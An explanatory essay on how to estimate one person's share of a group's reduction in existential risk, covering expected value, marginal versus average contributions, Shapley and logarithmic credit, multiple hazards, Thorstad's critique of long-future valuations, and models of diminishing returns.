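# Estimating one person's contribution to a joint reduction in existential risk

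## What it means to share a reduction in catastrophe risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. People who try to reduce the risk of one rarely work alone. Scientists, engineers, civil servants, campaigners and donors may all work on the same risk, and if the catastrophe never happens, none of them can identify the part they prevented. Estimating one person's contribution means working out how much of the joint fall in risk is due to that person. This involves some division, but it is harder to decide what "due to" means, because the phrase has several ordinary meanings that lead to different estimates for the same work.

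### Catastrophe and probability

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), calls a risk existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy its potential for desirable development permanently and drastically. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Toby Ord's shorter definition from his book *The Precipice*: an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's definition leaves room for other animals and for whatever may succeed *Homo sapiens*, and he does not mean that only humans count.

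Both definitions cover more than extinction, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why they should. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only when it comes early. Some outcomes without extinction seem about as bad. The survivors of a nuclear war might never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world, or climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. On Greaves's account, one natural approach is to call an event an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as early extinction, or worse.

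The definition of catastrophe affects the size of the risk reduction that people later divide. Someone who counts permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe will estimate a higher total risk than someone who counts only extinction. A person who works against dictatorship may then have a share of the reduction that they would not have if only extinction counted. The period also matters, because a project that only postpones a catastrophe from 2090 to 2110 lowers the risk for this century but not the risk over all time.

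Bostrom treats the probability of an existential catastrophe as a degree of belief, roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. He does so because nobody can calculate this probability from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. In his example, a cave either holds a hungry lion or doesn't, but it is unsafe for a traveller who cannot tell which. The observer must also allow for mistakes in the analysis, which can matter more than the resulting estimate when a risk is poorly understood. Bostrom reported in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20% for the total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the matter, and that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

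A group's joint reduction in risk is the difference between the probability of catastrophe if nobody in the group does the work and the probability if the group does it, both judged on the same evidence. The evidence must be the same because, if probability is a degree of belief, it can also fall when people learn something new. Astronomers who calculate that an asteroid will miss the Earth lower everyone's estimate of the danger, but they don't change what happens, as engineers do when they deflect one.

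### A thousand people and one percentage point

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people together lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Their joint reduction is one percentage point in absolute terms, or 10% of the starting risk. People who confuse the two measures can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

One percentage point is 0.01, or 10,000 per million. Dividing it among 1,000 people gives

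0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00001,

which is 10 per million each. This is the average share. Some writers call one per million a "microdoom", so that the average member of this group averts ten microdooms.

The average does not measure any particular member's contribution. It would be the same if one engineer had achieved the whole reduction and the other 999 people had contributed nothing. It also does not measure how much the reduction would change with one more or one fewer person. Let *R*(*n*) be the reduction that *n* people achieve together. The average share is *R*(1,000) ÷ 1,000, while the loss from removing one person is *R*(1,000) − *R*(999). The example sets *R*(1,000) at one percentage point but does not specify *R*(999). If every person adds the same amount, the two figures are equal; otherwise they can differ greatly.

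Most writers on the subject use expected value to turn a share of the reduction into a reason for acting. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit defines the expected benefit of an act as the possible benefit multiplied by the chance that the act will produce it. If an act has several possible effects, its expected value is the sum of the expected benefits minus the sum of the expected harms. In a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit gives the example of an act with a 1/2 chance of saving twenty lives and a 1/5 chance of causing five deaths. Its expected value is 20/2 − 5/5, or nine lives.

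The same draft uses an example to show what expected value is for. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in the same shaft and equally likely to be in A or B. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing the third gate saves nine wherever they are. The expected values are five, five and nine lives, so the rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know that one of the other gates would save all ten. Expected value depends on the evidence people had when they made a choice, so someone whose work on a catastrophic risk turns out to have changed nothing may still have chosen well.

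If *V* is the difference in value between a future without the catastrophe and a future with it, a contribution of 10 per million has an expected value of *V* ÷ 100,000. Opinions about *V* differ enormously. Greaves points out that some ethical views, such as those that give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, may not even treat early extinction as bad. People who disagree about *V* can still agree that a contribution is 10 per million, so it makes sense to state contributions as changes in probability and value them afterwards. The two steps are not fully separate, because deciding which events count as catastrophes already involves judging how much value they would destroy.

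### Loss, credit and decision

Someone who asks "What is my share?" may want to know how much of the reduction would disappear without them, how much credit they deserve, or whether to join the group at all.

An example with two people shows that these questions have different answers. Only Ana can design a vaccine against a dangerous virus, and only Ben can manufacture it. The probability of catastrophe falls from 10% to 9% if both do their part, and stays at 10% otherwise.

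| | Ben works | Ben stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana works** | 9% | 10% |
| **Ana stays away** | 10% | 10% |

Without Ana, the whole reduction of 10,000 per million would be lost, and the same is true of Ben. Each of them therefore makes a marginal contribution of 10,000 per million, and the two contributions add up to 20,000, twice the actual reduction. This is not a contradiction, because each contribution is measured against a different alternative. Ana's is the difference in risk between the actual world and one in which Ben still works but she doesn't, while Ben's is the difference between the actual world and one in which Ana still works but he doesn't. The two differences need not add up to the total reduction.

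Unlike marginal contributions, shares of credit must add up to the total reduction. Ana and Ben were equally necessary, so an even split gives each of them 5,000 per million. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint product, gives the same result here. If either of them could have done the whole task alone, and both did it anyway, removing one person would not change the reduction. Both marginal contributions would then be zero, but an even split would still give each person half the credit.

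Calculating a person's marginal contribution means holding everyone else's conduct fixed, which is sometimes unrealistic. If Carla, who is as able as Ana, would have designed the vaccine had Ana declined, then Ana's counterfactual contribution is zero, because the world would have been just as safe without her. Parfit gives an example of how this can differ from the ordinary way of talking about who helped whom. A rescuer can easily save either one person's life or another person's arm. If the rescuer does not save the life, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. In everyday speech, saving the life would be the greater benefit. Parfit holds that, when deciding what to do, the rescuer should ignore that benefit and save the arm.

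Ana has to decide whether to work on the vaccine before she knows what Ben will do. Suppose that each of them could instead work alone on a different project that lowers the risk by 3,000 per million, and that reductions from separate projects add up. If both work on the vaccine, the total reduction is 10,000 per million. If both work on their other projects, it is 6,000. If only one works on the vaccine, it is 3,000, because the vaccine work is wasted and only the other person's project lowers the risk.

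Let *p* be the probability that Ben turns up. Joining him gains 7,000 if he does (10,000 in place of 3,000) and loses 3,000 if he does not (3,000 in place of 6,000). Ana should join if

7,000*p* − 3,000(1 − *p*) > 0,

which holds whenever *p* is above 0.3. Her half of the credit appears nowhere in the calculation. The 10,000 per million that would vanish without her does not settle the matter either, because that figure takes Ben's presence for granted and ignores the other project.

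In the table of totals, if Ana and Ben each expect the other to go elsewhere, both will go elsewhere. Each will have chosen correctly given what the other did, yet together they will fall 4,000 per million short of what they could have achieved. The legal philosopher Donald Regan thought such cases exposed a flaw in moral theories that are based on the consequences of individual acts. Parfit replied that the other's conduct is part of each person's circumstances, and that two people who know each other's aims will usually both head for the best outcome because it is the obvious choice for both. He allowed that we can also judge the pair, and say that each acted rightly but together they did worse than they could have. But in his view a group makes no decisions beyond those of its members. In 1984 he had held instead that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do together.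 For someone choosing a career, his later view is more usable, provided they forecast honestly what other people will do.

### A small shift or a small chance

With 1,000 people, it is seldom obvious whether anyone is in Ana's position. A contribution of 10 per million can come about in two different ways, which we can compare by picturing a bag of a million balls. Someone will eventually draw one ball, and if it is black, there is a catastrophe. At the start, 100,000 balls are black, and the group's work turns 10,000 of them white.

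In one version, each member reliably turns ten balls white. Without a given member, the bag would hold 90,010 black balls instead of 90,000, so that person's work is certain to lower the risk from 9.001% to 9%.

In the other version the project succeeds or fails as a whole. For each member there is a chance of one in 1,000 of being pivotal, meaning that the project would have failed without them and left all 100,000 black balls in place. The rest of the time the others would have managed anyway, and the member's absence would have changed nothing. The average number of black balls without that person is

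(0.001 × 100,000) + (0.999 × 90,000) = 90,010,

exactly as before. Expected value treats the two cases alike, because multiplying either one by *V* gives the same product.

Parfit draws a similar parallel between tiny chances of a great benefit and certain but tiny benefits to a great many people. He thinks it is a mistake to ignore either, but admits that the case for counting the tiny benefits is less secure, because it is more plausible to deny that an unnoticeable benefit is a benefit than to deny that a small chance is a chance. This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with catastrophe risk, because even the worker who reliably turns ten balls white is providing a chance. Those ten balls matter only if someone would have drawn one of them, which has a probability of one in 100,000. For the member of the all-or-nothing project, the probability of being pivotal (one in 1,000) times the probability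 that the project's 10,000 balls matter (one in 100) is also one in 100,000. Luck enters at a different point for each person, but they are equally likely to be the reason that a catastrophe did not happen, and most people in either position will never be the reason.

### Where the question came from

The problem is older than the study of existential risk. In a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics, Parfit argued against the common belief that no single person's act makes a difference in a very large group. His examples were rescue missions, elections and pints of water for thirsty men in a desert.

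Bostrom cautiously estimated that a catastrophe would destroy 10 million billion future lives. From this he calculated that lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million human lives. That reduction is 0.01 per million, a thousandth of the average share in the group of 1,000. His figure assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, so readers who reject either assumption will get a different figure or be unable to calculate one.

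Once such small reductions in risk seemed worth having, people choosing a career wanted to know how much they could lower the risk themselves. Much of the later work concerns artificial intelligence. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, for example, models how much one additional career would lower the risk. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, discusses the worry that such work is a bet on a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff. As the title suggests, a high probability of catastrophe does not resolve that worry, because it depends on the probability that one person makes the difference.

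## Calculating with percentage points

Authors state reductions in risk as fractions, percentage points, lives or centuries of survival. The mathematics of converting between these is simple, but each conversion depends on an assumption, for example about the starting risk, the other hazards people face or later centuries. A wrong assumption can make the estimate of one person's contribution several times too high or too low.

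### Points, parts per million and lives

To turn a contribution into lives, multiply it by the number of people the catastrophe would kill. If 8 billion people are alive and all of them would die, one per million is worth

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

expected lives. The average member of the group of 1,000, with a share of 10 per million, saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and the whole group, with its 10,000 per million, saves 80 million. Nobody should expect to see 80 million survivors. The figure is an average of a 99% chance that the work saves no one and a 1% chance that it saves everyone.

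This conversion leaves out future generations, and it works only for extinction. A permanent world dictatorship might kill few people, so someone who makes one less likely could have a contribution of 10 per million and save hardly any lives.

### Relative and absolute reductions

A relative reduction is a fraction of the starting risk. If the starting risk is *r*₀ and the relative reduction is *f*, the absolute reduction is *f* × *r*₀. A "10% reduction", taken as relative, therefore amounts to very different things:

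| Starting risk | Risk afterwards | Absolute reduction | Average share among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 7 points | 70 per million |
| 10% | 9% | 1 point | 10 per million |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 points | 1 per million |

An absolute reduction of 10% would lower a 70% risk to 60% and a 10% risk to zero, and would be impossible for a 1% risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that people use "reduction" in both the relative and the absolute sense. A fall from 100% to 80% is a 20% reduction in both senses, a fall from 10% to 8% is one only in the relative sense, and a fall from 30% to 10% is one only in the absolute sense. Someone who mistakes a relative figure for an absolute one overstates the contribution by a factor of 1/*r*₀, where *r*₀ is the initial risk. This factor is about 1.4 when the initial risk is 70% and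 100 when it is 1%.

Relative reductions are convenient when a catastrophe must get past several defences. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to recover. Humanity dies out only if all three fail. *Defense in depth*, an encyclopaedia entry on the same idea, adds that halving the chance that a disaster gets past any one defence also halves the total risk, however large or small that chance was.

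Suppose that prevention fails with probability 80%, that response then fails with probability 50%, and that resilience then fails with probability 25%. The risk of extinction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%, and halving any of the three numbers brings it to 5%. The effect of a five-point improvement, however, depends on which defence improves, so a team can't work out how much it reduced extinction risk from the improvement in its own defence alone. Cutting the failure rate of prevention from 80% to 75% lowers extinction risk by about 0.6 percentage points, while cutting that of resilience from 25% to 20% lowers it by two.

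### When there are several hazards

Most groups work on one hazard among many. If a group's own hazard carries a 10% risk, the other hazards together carry 20%, and they are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28%. Cutting the group's hazard to 9% raises the chance of survival to 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.728 and lowers the total risk to 27.2%. The total falls by 0.8 points rather than 1, so the average share is 8 per million instead of 10. The reduction is smaller because another catastrophe happens anyway in a fifth of the cases in which the group prevents its own.

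For any number of independent hazards with risks *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the total is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

as Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, sets it out, and each *p* can in turn be a product of the failure rates of several defences. A cut of *d* in one hazard lowers the total by *d* times the chance of surviving all the others.

The reduction in total risk depends on whether the individual risks are independent. In one of his models, Thorstad assumes for simplicity that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never occur in the same century. The risks then add, so the total falls from 30% to 29% and the group removes a full percentage point. Assuming independence can also overstate the reduction. If a breakdown of government makes every hazard worse at once, worlds where the group prevents one catastrophe are unusually likely to suffer another.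 If half of them do, the group has reduced the total risk by half a percentage point.

Toby Ord's estimates show roughly how large the correction is in practice. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces the main figures from his 2020 book for risk over a hundred years: about 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for unforeseen hazards of human origin, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord puts the total at one in six. If the hazards are independent, the chance of surviving everything except artificial intelligence is (5/6) ÷ (9/10), or about 0.93, so reducing the risk from artificial intelligence by one percentage point reduces the total by 0.93 points. This 7% correction hardly matters given the uncertainty in the estimates. Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some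 thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this is overconfident.

When the other risks are large, reducing one risk by many percentage points can add little to the overall chance of survival. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) describes a world with a 4% chance of surviving one hazard and a 40% chance of surviving another, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings it only to 3.2%, although that increase is eight times as large in percentage points.

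In their first experiment, 783 American adults divided an imaginary $100 million among three hazards to minimize the chance that any of them would strike. The participants rightly gave more to hazards that were cheaper to reduce, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the hazards that humanity was least likely to survive. The experimenters drew the survival chances from between 1% and 99%, so this mistake matters more than it would at the levels most authors discuss. With hazards of 10% and 1%, reducing the larger by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.99 points, while reducing the smaller by one point lowers it by 0.9.

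Adding all hazards into one total assumes that the catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, another encyclopaedia entry, argues that this is usually close enough, because the difference in value between extinction and permanent collapse is small compared with how much worse both are than a good future. It makes an exception for catastrophes that would create suffering on a vast scale. It also repeats Ord's warning that some technologies raise both existential risk and the value of the future, so judging them by total risk alone ignores the value they add.

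### When one cut follows another

If two teams work on a 20% risk and each halves the risk it finds, the first team lowers it from 20% to 10% and the second from 10% to 5%. The first has removed ten percentage points and the second five, although they did equally good work. If they had worked in the opposite order, each would have had the other's figure.

In general, if successive teams make relative cuts *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, the remaining risk is

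*r* = *r*₀(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…

The order makes no difference to the product, so the risk ends at 5% either way. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln *r*₀ − ln *r* = −ln(1 − *f*₁) − ln(1 − *f*₂) − …

Each team now has its own term, which stays the same regardless of when the team does its work. A halving contributes ln 2, or about 0.693, so each team has half of the logarithmic total and is credited with half of the 15 points, or 7.5. The Shapley value gives the same division. If one team halved the risk and the other cut it by a fifth, the risk would end at 8%, a fall of 12 points. The halving would account for 10 of those points if it came first and 8 if it came second, and its logarithmic share is about 9.1.

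When many people each make a small contribution, the order in which they act matters much less. Suppose that 1,000 people take the risk from 10% to 9%, and each cuts the remaining risk by the same fraction, about 0.0105%. The first person to act reduces the risk by 10.5 in a million and the last by 9.5, so crediting each person with the average of 10 in a million is off by at most about 5%.

Logarithmic shares are meant for dividing credit, and they can mislead a team that is still deciding whether to work. If the other team will halve the risk anyway, joining lowers it from 10% to 5%, and the figure to use is five percentage points. The method also assumes that each team removes the same fraction of the risk whatever the order in which they work. This fails if two teams would both repair the same faulty alarm, because the later one would have nothing left to repair. And if any team removes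 the risk entirely, its logarithm is infinite and it receives all the credit, even for halvings that others made first.

Howes considers a related scale, the log-odds, which is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). At small risks it nearly agrees with the plain logarithm, but at 20% the two differ a little. The fall from 20% to 10% is 0.81 on the log-odds scale and the fall from 10% to 5% is 0.75, while the plain logarithm gives both falls the same value. Howes was looking for a scale on which every step down would be worth the same resources, and ended up unsure that one exists. He suggests it may be better to keep probabilities separate from the value of outcomes, as stating contributions in parts per million does.

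### When the size of the group is uncertain

Few people know how many others are working on the same risk. Suppose that the group will lower the risk by one point in total, and that it has either 500 or 2,000 members, with equal probability. The average share is 20 per million in a group of 500 and 5 per million in a group of 2,000, so the expected average share is

(20 + 5) ÷ 2 = 12.5 per million.

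Dividing by the mean size, 1,250, gives 8 per million, which is about a third too low. This is because going from 1,250 people down to 500 adds 12 per million to each share, while going up to 2,000 subtracts only 3 per million.

The figure of 8 per million is the average reduction per person for a funder who supports two such groups, one of each size, because 2,500 people then achieve two percentage points. It is also the right expected share when the reduction grows in proportion to the group. If 500 people would achieve 0.4 points and 2,000 people 1.6, the expected total is still one point, but every member has a share of 8 per million whatever the group's size. An estimator therefore needs to ask, before averaging, whether a bigger group would also achieve more.

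Thorstad finds the same slip in Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity. They estimated separately how many biological catastrophes to expect, how many life-years each would destroy and how much the spending would help, then divided the cost by the product of the three. The result does not necessarily equal the expected cost per life-year. The quantities also depend on one another, since a future with more catastrophes has fewer life-years to lose.

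### Risk that returns every century

The calculations so far cover a single period. If there are *N* periods, each with the same risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. At 10% per century, this is 65% over ten centuries. If a group's combined work cuts only the current century's risk to 9%, the ten-century risk falls by 0.39 percentage points. The risk over a hundred centuries falls by only 0.3 per million, because another catastrophe would almost certainly happen in that time. A contribution in parts per million therefore means little unless the period is stated.

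Thorstad thinks that confusion on this point has made reducing risk look more valuable than it is. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point assumes that humanity will last a billion years if it survives this century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, the risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many who cite such figures put this century's risk nearer 15 or 20%.

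Thorstad develops the argument in *High risk, low reward* with a model that he takes from Ord. Every century has the same value and the same risk *r*, and a catastrophe ends everything. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

If existential risk is 10% per century, humanity's expected survival is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine centuries. If people cut this century's risk to 9% and later risks stay at 10%, expected survival rises to 0.91 ÷ 0.1, or 9.1 centuries. The gain is a tenth of a century, or ten years. Divided equally among 1,000 people, that is about three and a half days each.

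In this model, a relative cut of *f* in the current century's risk is worth *f* centuries. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and even removing it completely is worth only one century. An absolute cut of *d* from a starting risk of *r* is worth *d* ÷ *r* centuries, so a cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth a whole century at 1% risk, a tenth of a century at 10% and a twentieth at 20%. Thorstad concludes that high risk, if it persists, is a reason to expect less from work to reduce it, because whoever survives this century will probably not last much longer. People who believe the risk is high usually take that as a reason to do the work.

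In one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, a $250 billion programme cut biological risk by 1%, at a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. When Thorstad added other hazards, bringing the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the programme would help only in the present century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. For comparison, he takes about $100 per life-year as the cost of good work in global health.

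More generous assumptions raise the gain less than one might expect. If the group could cut the risk from 10% to 9% in this century and every future one, the gain would be 1.1 centuries. If the *N*th century from now were *N* times as valuable as the present one, making that cut only in this century would be worth one present century. If it were *N*² times as valuable, the same cut would be worth 19 present centuries.

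The usual reply is that the risk will not persist. On what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period, perhaps because it has acquired destructive technologies before learning to control them, and will be much safer if it gets through. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries with a risk of *r* in each, and let *S* be the expected number of centuries that humanity survives once it is safe. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth

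*f*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)*S*

centuries. Nearly all the value can come from the term with *S*, which multiplies the absolute cut by the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous centuries and by the length of the safe period. If danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1%, *S* is 999 and this term is 0.01 × 0.9 × 999, or about nine centuries. With other assumptions, lowering this century's risk from 10% to 9% gains the following number of centuries:

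| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 39 | 0.7 |

So two people can agree that the group reduces this century's existential risk by one percentage point, yet disagree by a factor of nearly a thousand about the value of that reduction. The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

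Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. Some authors hope that humanity will grow wiser or more united, but he calculates that uniting the largest countries would make their leaders care at most about twenty times more about existential risk, since each of those countries already contains at least 5% of the world's population. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural hazards at only one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad treats Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument as among the best. Aschenbrenner models a society that gains less and less from extra consumption as it grows richer, and so spends more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that new technology, more than consumption, creates the worst hazards, and that safety benefits the whole world, so each country would rather leave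 others to pay for it. He sets aside the suggestion that advanced artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* defends something like Aschenbrenner's view, that as people become richer and cleverer they should keep buying safety until more of it costs more than it is worth. With a long future at stake, the risk at that point could be far below the levels in Thorstad's tables. Even 0.01% per century, the lowest he tries for the safe period, gives humanity only about a million years on average. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* grants for the sake of argument that the risk never gets close to zero, but argues that advanced technology might still produce enormous welfare in a short time, for instance in large numbers of happy digital minds. The few centuries gained could then be worth far more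 than centuries like ours.

The calculation can allow for uncertainty about whether the risk will fall. Suppose that someone gives a 10% probability to the risk falling to 0.1% per century after two centuries, and otherwise expects it to stay at 10% per century for ever. Cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9% is then worth 0.1 × 9.0 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about one century, which is ten times its value if the risk is sure to persist. At a probability of 1% the cut is worth 0.19 centuries, still almost double. Thorstad's finding that the arguments for a safer future are inconclusive is compatible with either probability. His objection applies most strongly to people who multiply this century's percentage points by the full length of a long future without having much reason to expect that future.

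## What one more person adds when progress is gradual

The 1,000 people who lower the risk from 10% to 9% have an average share of 10 per million, but someone thinking of joining them needs to know how much further the risk would fall if they did. That depends on the curve relating the joint reduction *R* to the number of people *N*. This section assumes a smooth curve, so each additional person makes some difference and the group has no threshold to cross.

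### Slope and average

On a graph of *R* against *N*, the average share *R*/*N* is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the group's point on the curve. The marginal contribution *R*′(*N*) is the slope of the curve at that point. In a group of 1,000, this is practically the same as *R*(1,000) − *R*(999).

The two slopes are equal at every *N* only if the curve is a straight line through the origin. If the line starts elsewhere, they differ. For example, if a few founders achieved half a percentage point, and the reduction has since grown by 5 per million with each person in the group, the average share among 1,000 people is still 10 per million, but a newcomer adds 5 per million.

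The marginal contribution divided by the average share is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage by which the reduction grows when the group grows by 1%. This is often easier to guess than the marginal contribution itself. If a group with 1% more people would achieve a 0.5% larger reduction, one person's marginal contribution is half the average share.

### Three curves through the same point

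If the reduction is proportional to the number of people, the thousandth person adds 10 per million and so did the first.

If the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people, then *R* = *k* ln *N* and the slope is *k* ÷ *N*. Since *k* = *R* ÷ ln *N*, the marginal contribution is

(*R* ÷ *N*) ÷ ln *N*,

or the average share divided by ln *N*. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so one more person adds 10 ÷ 6.9, or about 1.4 per million. On this curve every doubling of the group lowers the risk by the same amount, about 0.1 percentage points, and the step from 1,000 people to 2,000 achieves no more than the step from 10 to 20.

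A third possibility is that every doubling of effort removes the same fraction *f* of the risk that remains. There are about 9.97 doublings between one person and 1,000, so

10% × (1 − *f*)^9.97 = 9%,

which makes *f* about 1.05%. The remaining risk is then *r*(*N*) = *r*₀*N*^(−*b*), with *b* about 0.0153, and one more person lowers it by *br* ÷ *N*, again about 1.4 per million. Several published models of careers in AI safety use curves of this kind. The assumption is very different from the earlier one that each *person* removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, which gave the last of the 1,000 people a contribution of 9.5 per million. With a constant cut per doubling, it takes 1,000 more people to repeat the relative cut that the second person made alone.

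Adding a square-root curve for comparison, the figures are as follows.

| Curve | One more person adds (per million) | 1,000 more people add (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 10,000 |
| Square root | 5 | 4,142 |
| Logarithmic | 1.4 | 1,003 |
| Constant relative cut per doubling | 1.4 | 947 |

The last two curves agree closely because the group has removed only a tenth of the risk. If 1,000 people had lowered it from 10% to 1%, the average share would be 90 per million. One more person would then lower the risk by 13 per million on the logarithmic curve, but by only 3.3 per million if each doubling of the group cut the remaining risk by about 21%.

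On either curve, 1,000 marginal contributions of 1.4 per million each add up to about a seventh of the joint reduction. The total is smaller than the joint reduction because people in this group can largely replace one another, so if any one of them left, the others would make up most of the loss. Ana and Ben's marginal contributions added up to twice their joint reduction because the vaccine needed both of them.

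### Where the curves break down

The logarithmic curve gives absurd results when *N* is very small. The first person achieves nothing, because ln 1 is zero. The second achieves a tenth of what all 1,000 people achieve together, and the first 32 achieve half of it. The curve also cannot describe a field with no one in it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

One repair is to write *R* = *k* ln(*N* ÷ *N*₀), where *N*₀ is the size at which the group begins to have any effect. The marginal contribution is then the average share divided by ln(*N* ÷ *N*₀), which is 1.4 per million if the curve starts at one person, 2.2 if it starts at ten and 4.3 if it starts at 100. Two people who agree that returns are logarithmic and agree on what the group has achieved can therefore still differ by a factor of three about the next person's contribution, because they disagree about how large the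 group was when it began to have an effect. The curve with a constant cut per doubling has the same weakness, because the number of doublings depends on the starting size.

A field with only a handful of isolated researchers may have nobody to check their results or train their successors, and a newcomer who fills such a gap can add more than the average share. If the reduction grew with the square of the number of people, the marginal contribution would be twice the average, or 20 per million. Growth like that cannot continue for long, so a more plausible curve is S-shaped, steepening at first and flattening later. The average share rises as long as each newcomer adds more than the average, and peaks when a newcomer adds exactly the average. Before that peak, people who take the average share as their own contribution underestimate it.

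A field can also saturate as it grows. A logarithmic curve keeps rising as people join, but a group cannot remove more than the whole risk. This limit hardly matters in the running example, where bringing the risk to zero would take about 10³⁰ people. But if 1,000 people had lowered the risk from 10% to 1%, the same kind of curve would reach zero at about 2,150 people.

Real fields may run out of things to find well before that. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) models the rate of discovery as scientific output multiplied by the ease of discovery. Output grows along an S-shaped curve, while ease decays exponentially. Eventually ease falls faster than output rises, and the total number of discoveries levels off. The model fits the number of known mammal species over time quite well.

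To model saturation in probabilities, Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses a curve on which each unit of effort shifts the log-odds of a good outcome by the same amount, *α*. If *p* is the chance of a good outcome, a unit of effort raises it by *αp*(1 − *p*), which is largest at even odds and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The same work therefore reduces a 10% risk by about nine times as many percentage points as a 1% risk, but only slightly more than it reduces a 9% risk.

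Uncertainty about the starting risk matters more. Suppose the true risk is 1% with probability 0.9 and 91% with probability 0.1. The average is still 10%, but *p*(1 − *p*) averages only 0.017, compared with 0.09 if the risk is known to be 10%. The work is then worth less than a fifth as much, because the outcome is close to settled in either case. Forethought cautions that *α* varies enormously from problem to problem. The formula is therefore better for comparing levels of risk than for estimating a contribution from scratch.

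### Problems of unknown difficulty

The best-known argument for logarithmic returns starts from uncertainty about how much work a problem needs. In a 2014 essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling an open conjecture in mathematics. He supposes that work on such a problem achieves nothing until the total reaches some amount *D*, when the problem is completely solved. If everyone knew *D*, the chance of success would jump from zero to one at that point. For many such problems nobody knows *D* even to the nearest factor of ten, so the chance of success rises gradually as people do more work.

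He then assumes that *D* lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, with its probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that *D* is as likely to fall between 100 and 200 as between 10,000 and 20,000. After *z* units of work, the chance that people have solved the problem is

ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *x*),

and one more unit raises that chance by 1 ÷ (*zw*), where *w* = ln *y* − ln *x* is the width of the range on the logarithmic scale.

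In the running example, suppose that solving one problem would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and that it would take between 10 and 100,000 people. A thousand people then have an even chance of solving it, so together they lower the risk by one percentage point in expectation. One more person raises the chance of success by 1 ÷ (1,000 × 9.2), or about 0.011 percentage points, and so lowers the risk by 2.2 per million.

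One more person lowers the risk by more when the range is narrower. If the problem would take between 100 and 10,000 people, the chance of success is still even, but one more person lowers the risk by 4.3 per million. If it would take between one person and a million, one more person lowers the risk by 1.4 per million. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* states that the difference extra work makes is inversely proportional to the width of one's uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The essay also notes that the model ignores the value of partial solutions and assumes that everyone knows how much work the rest of the world will do.

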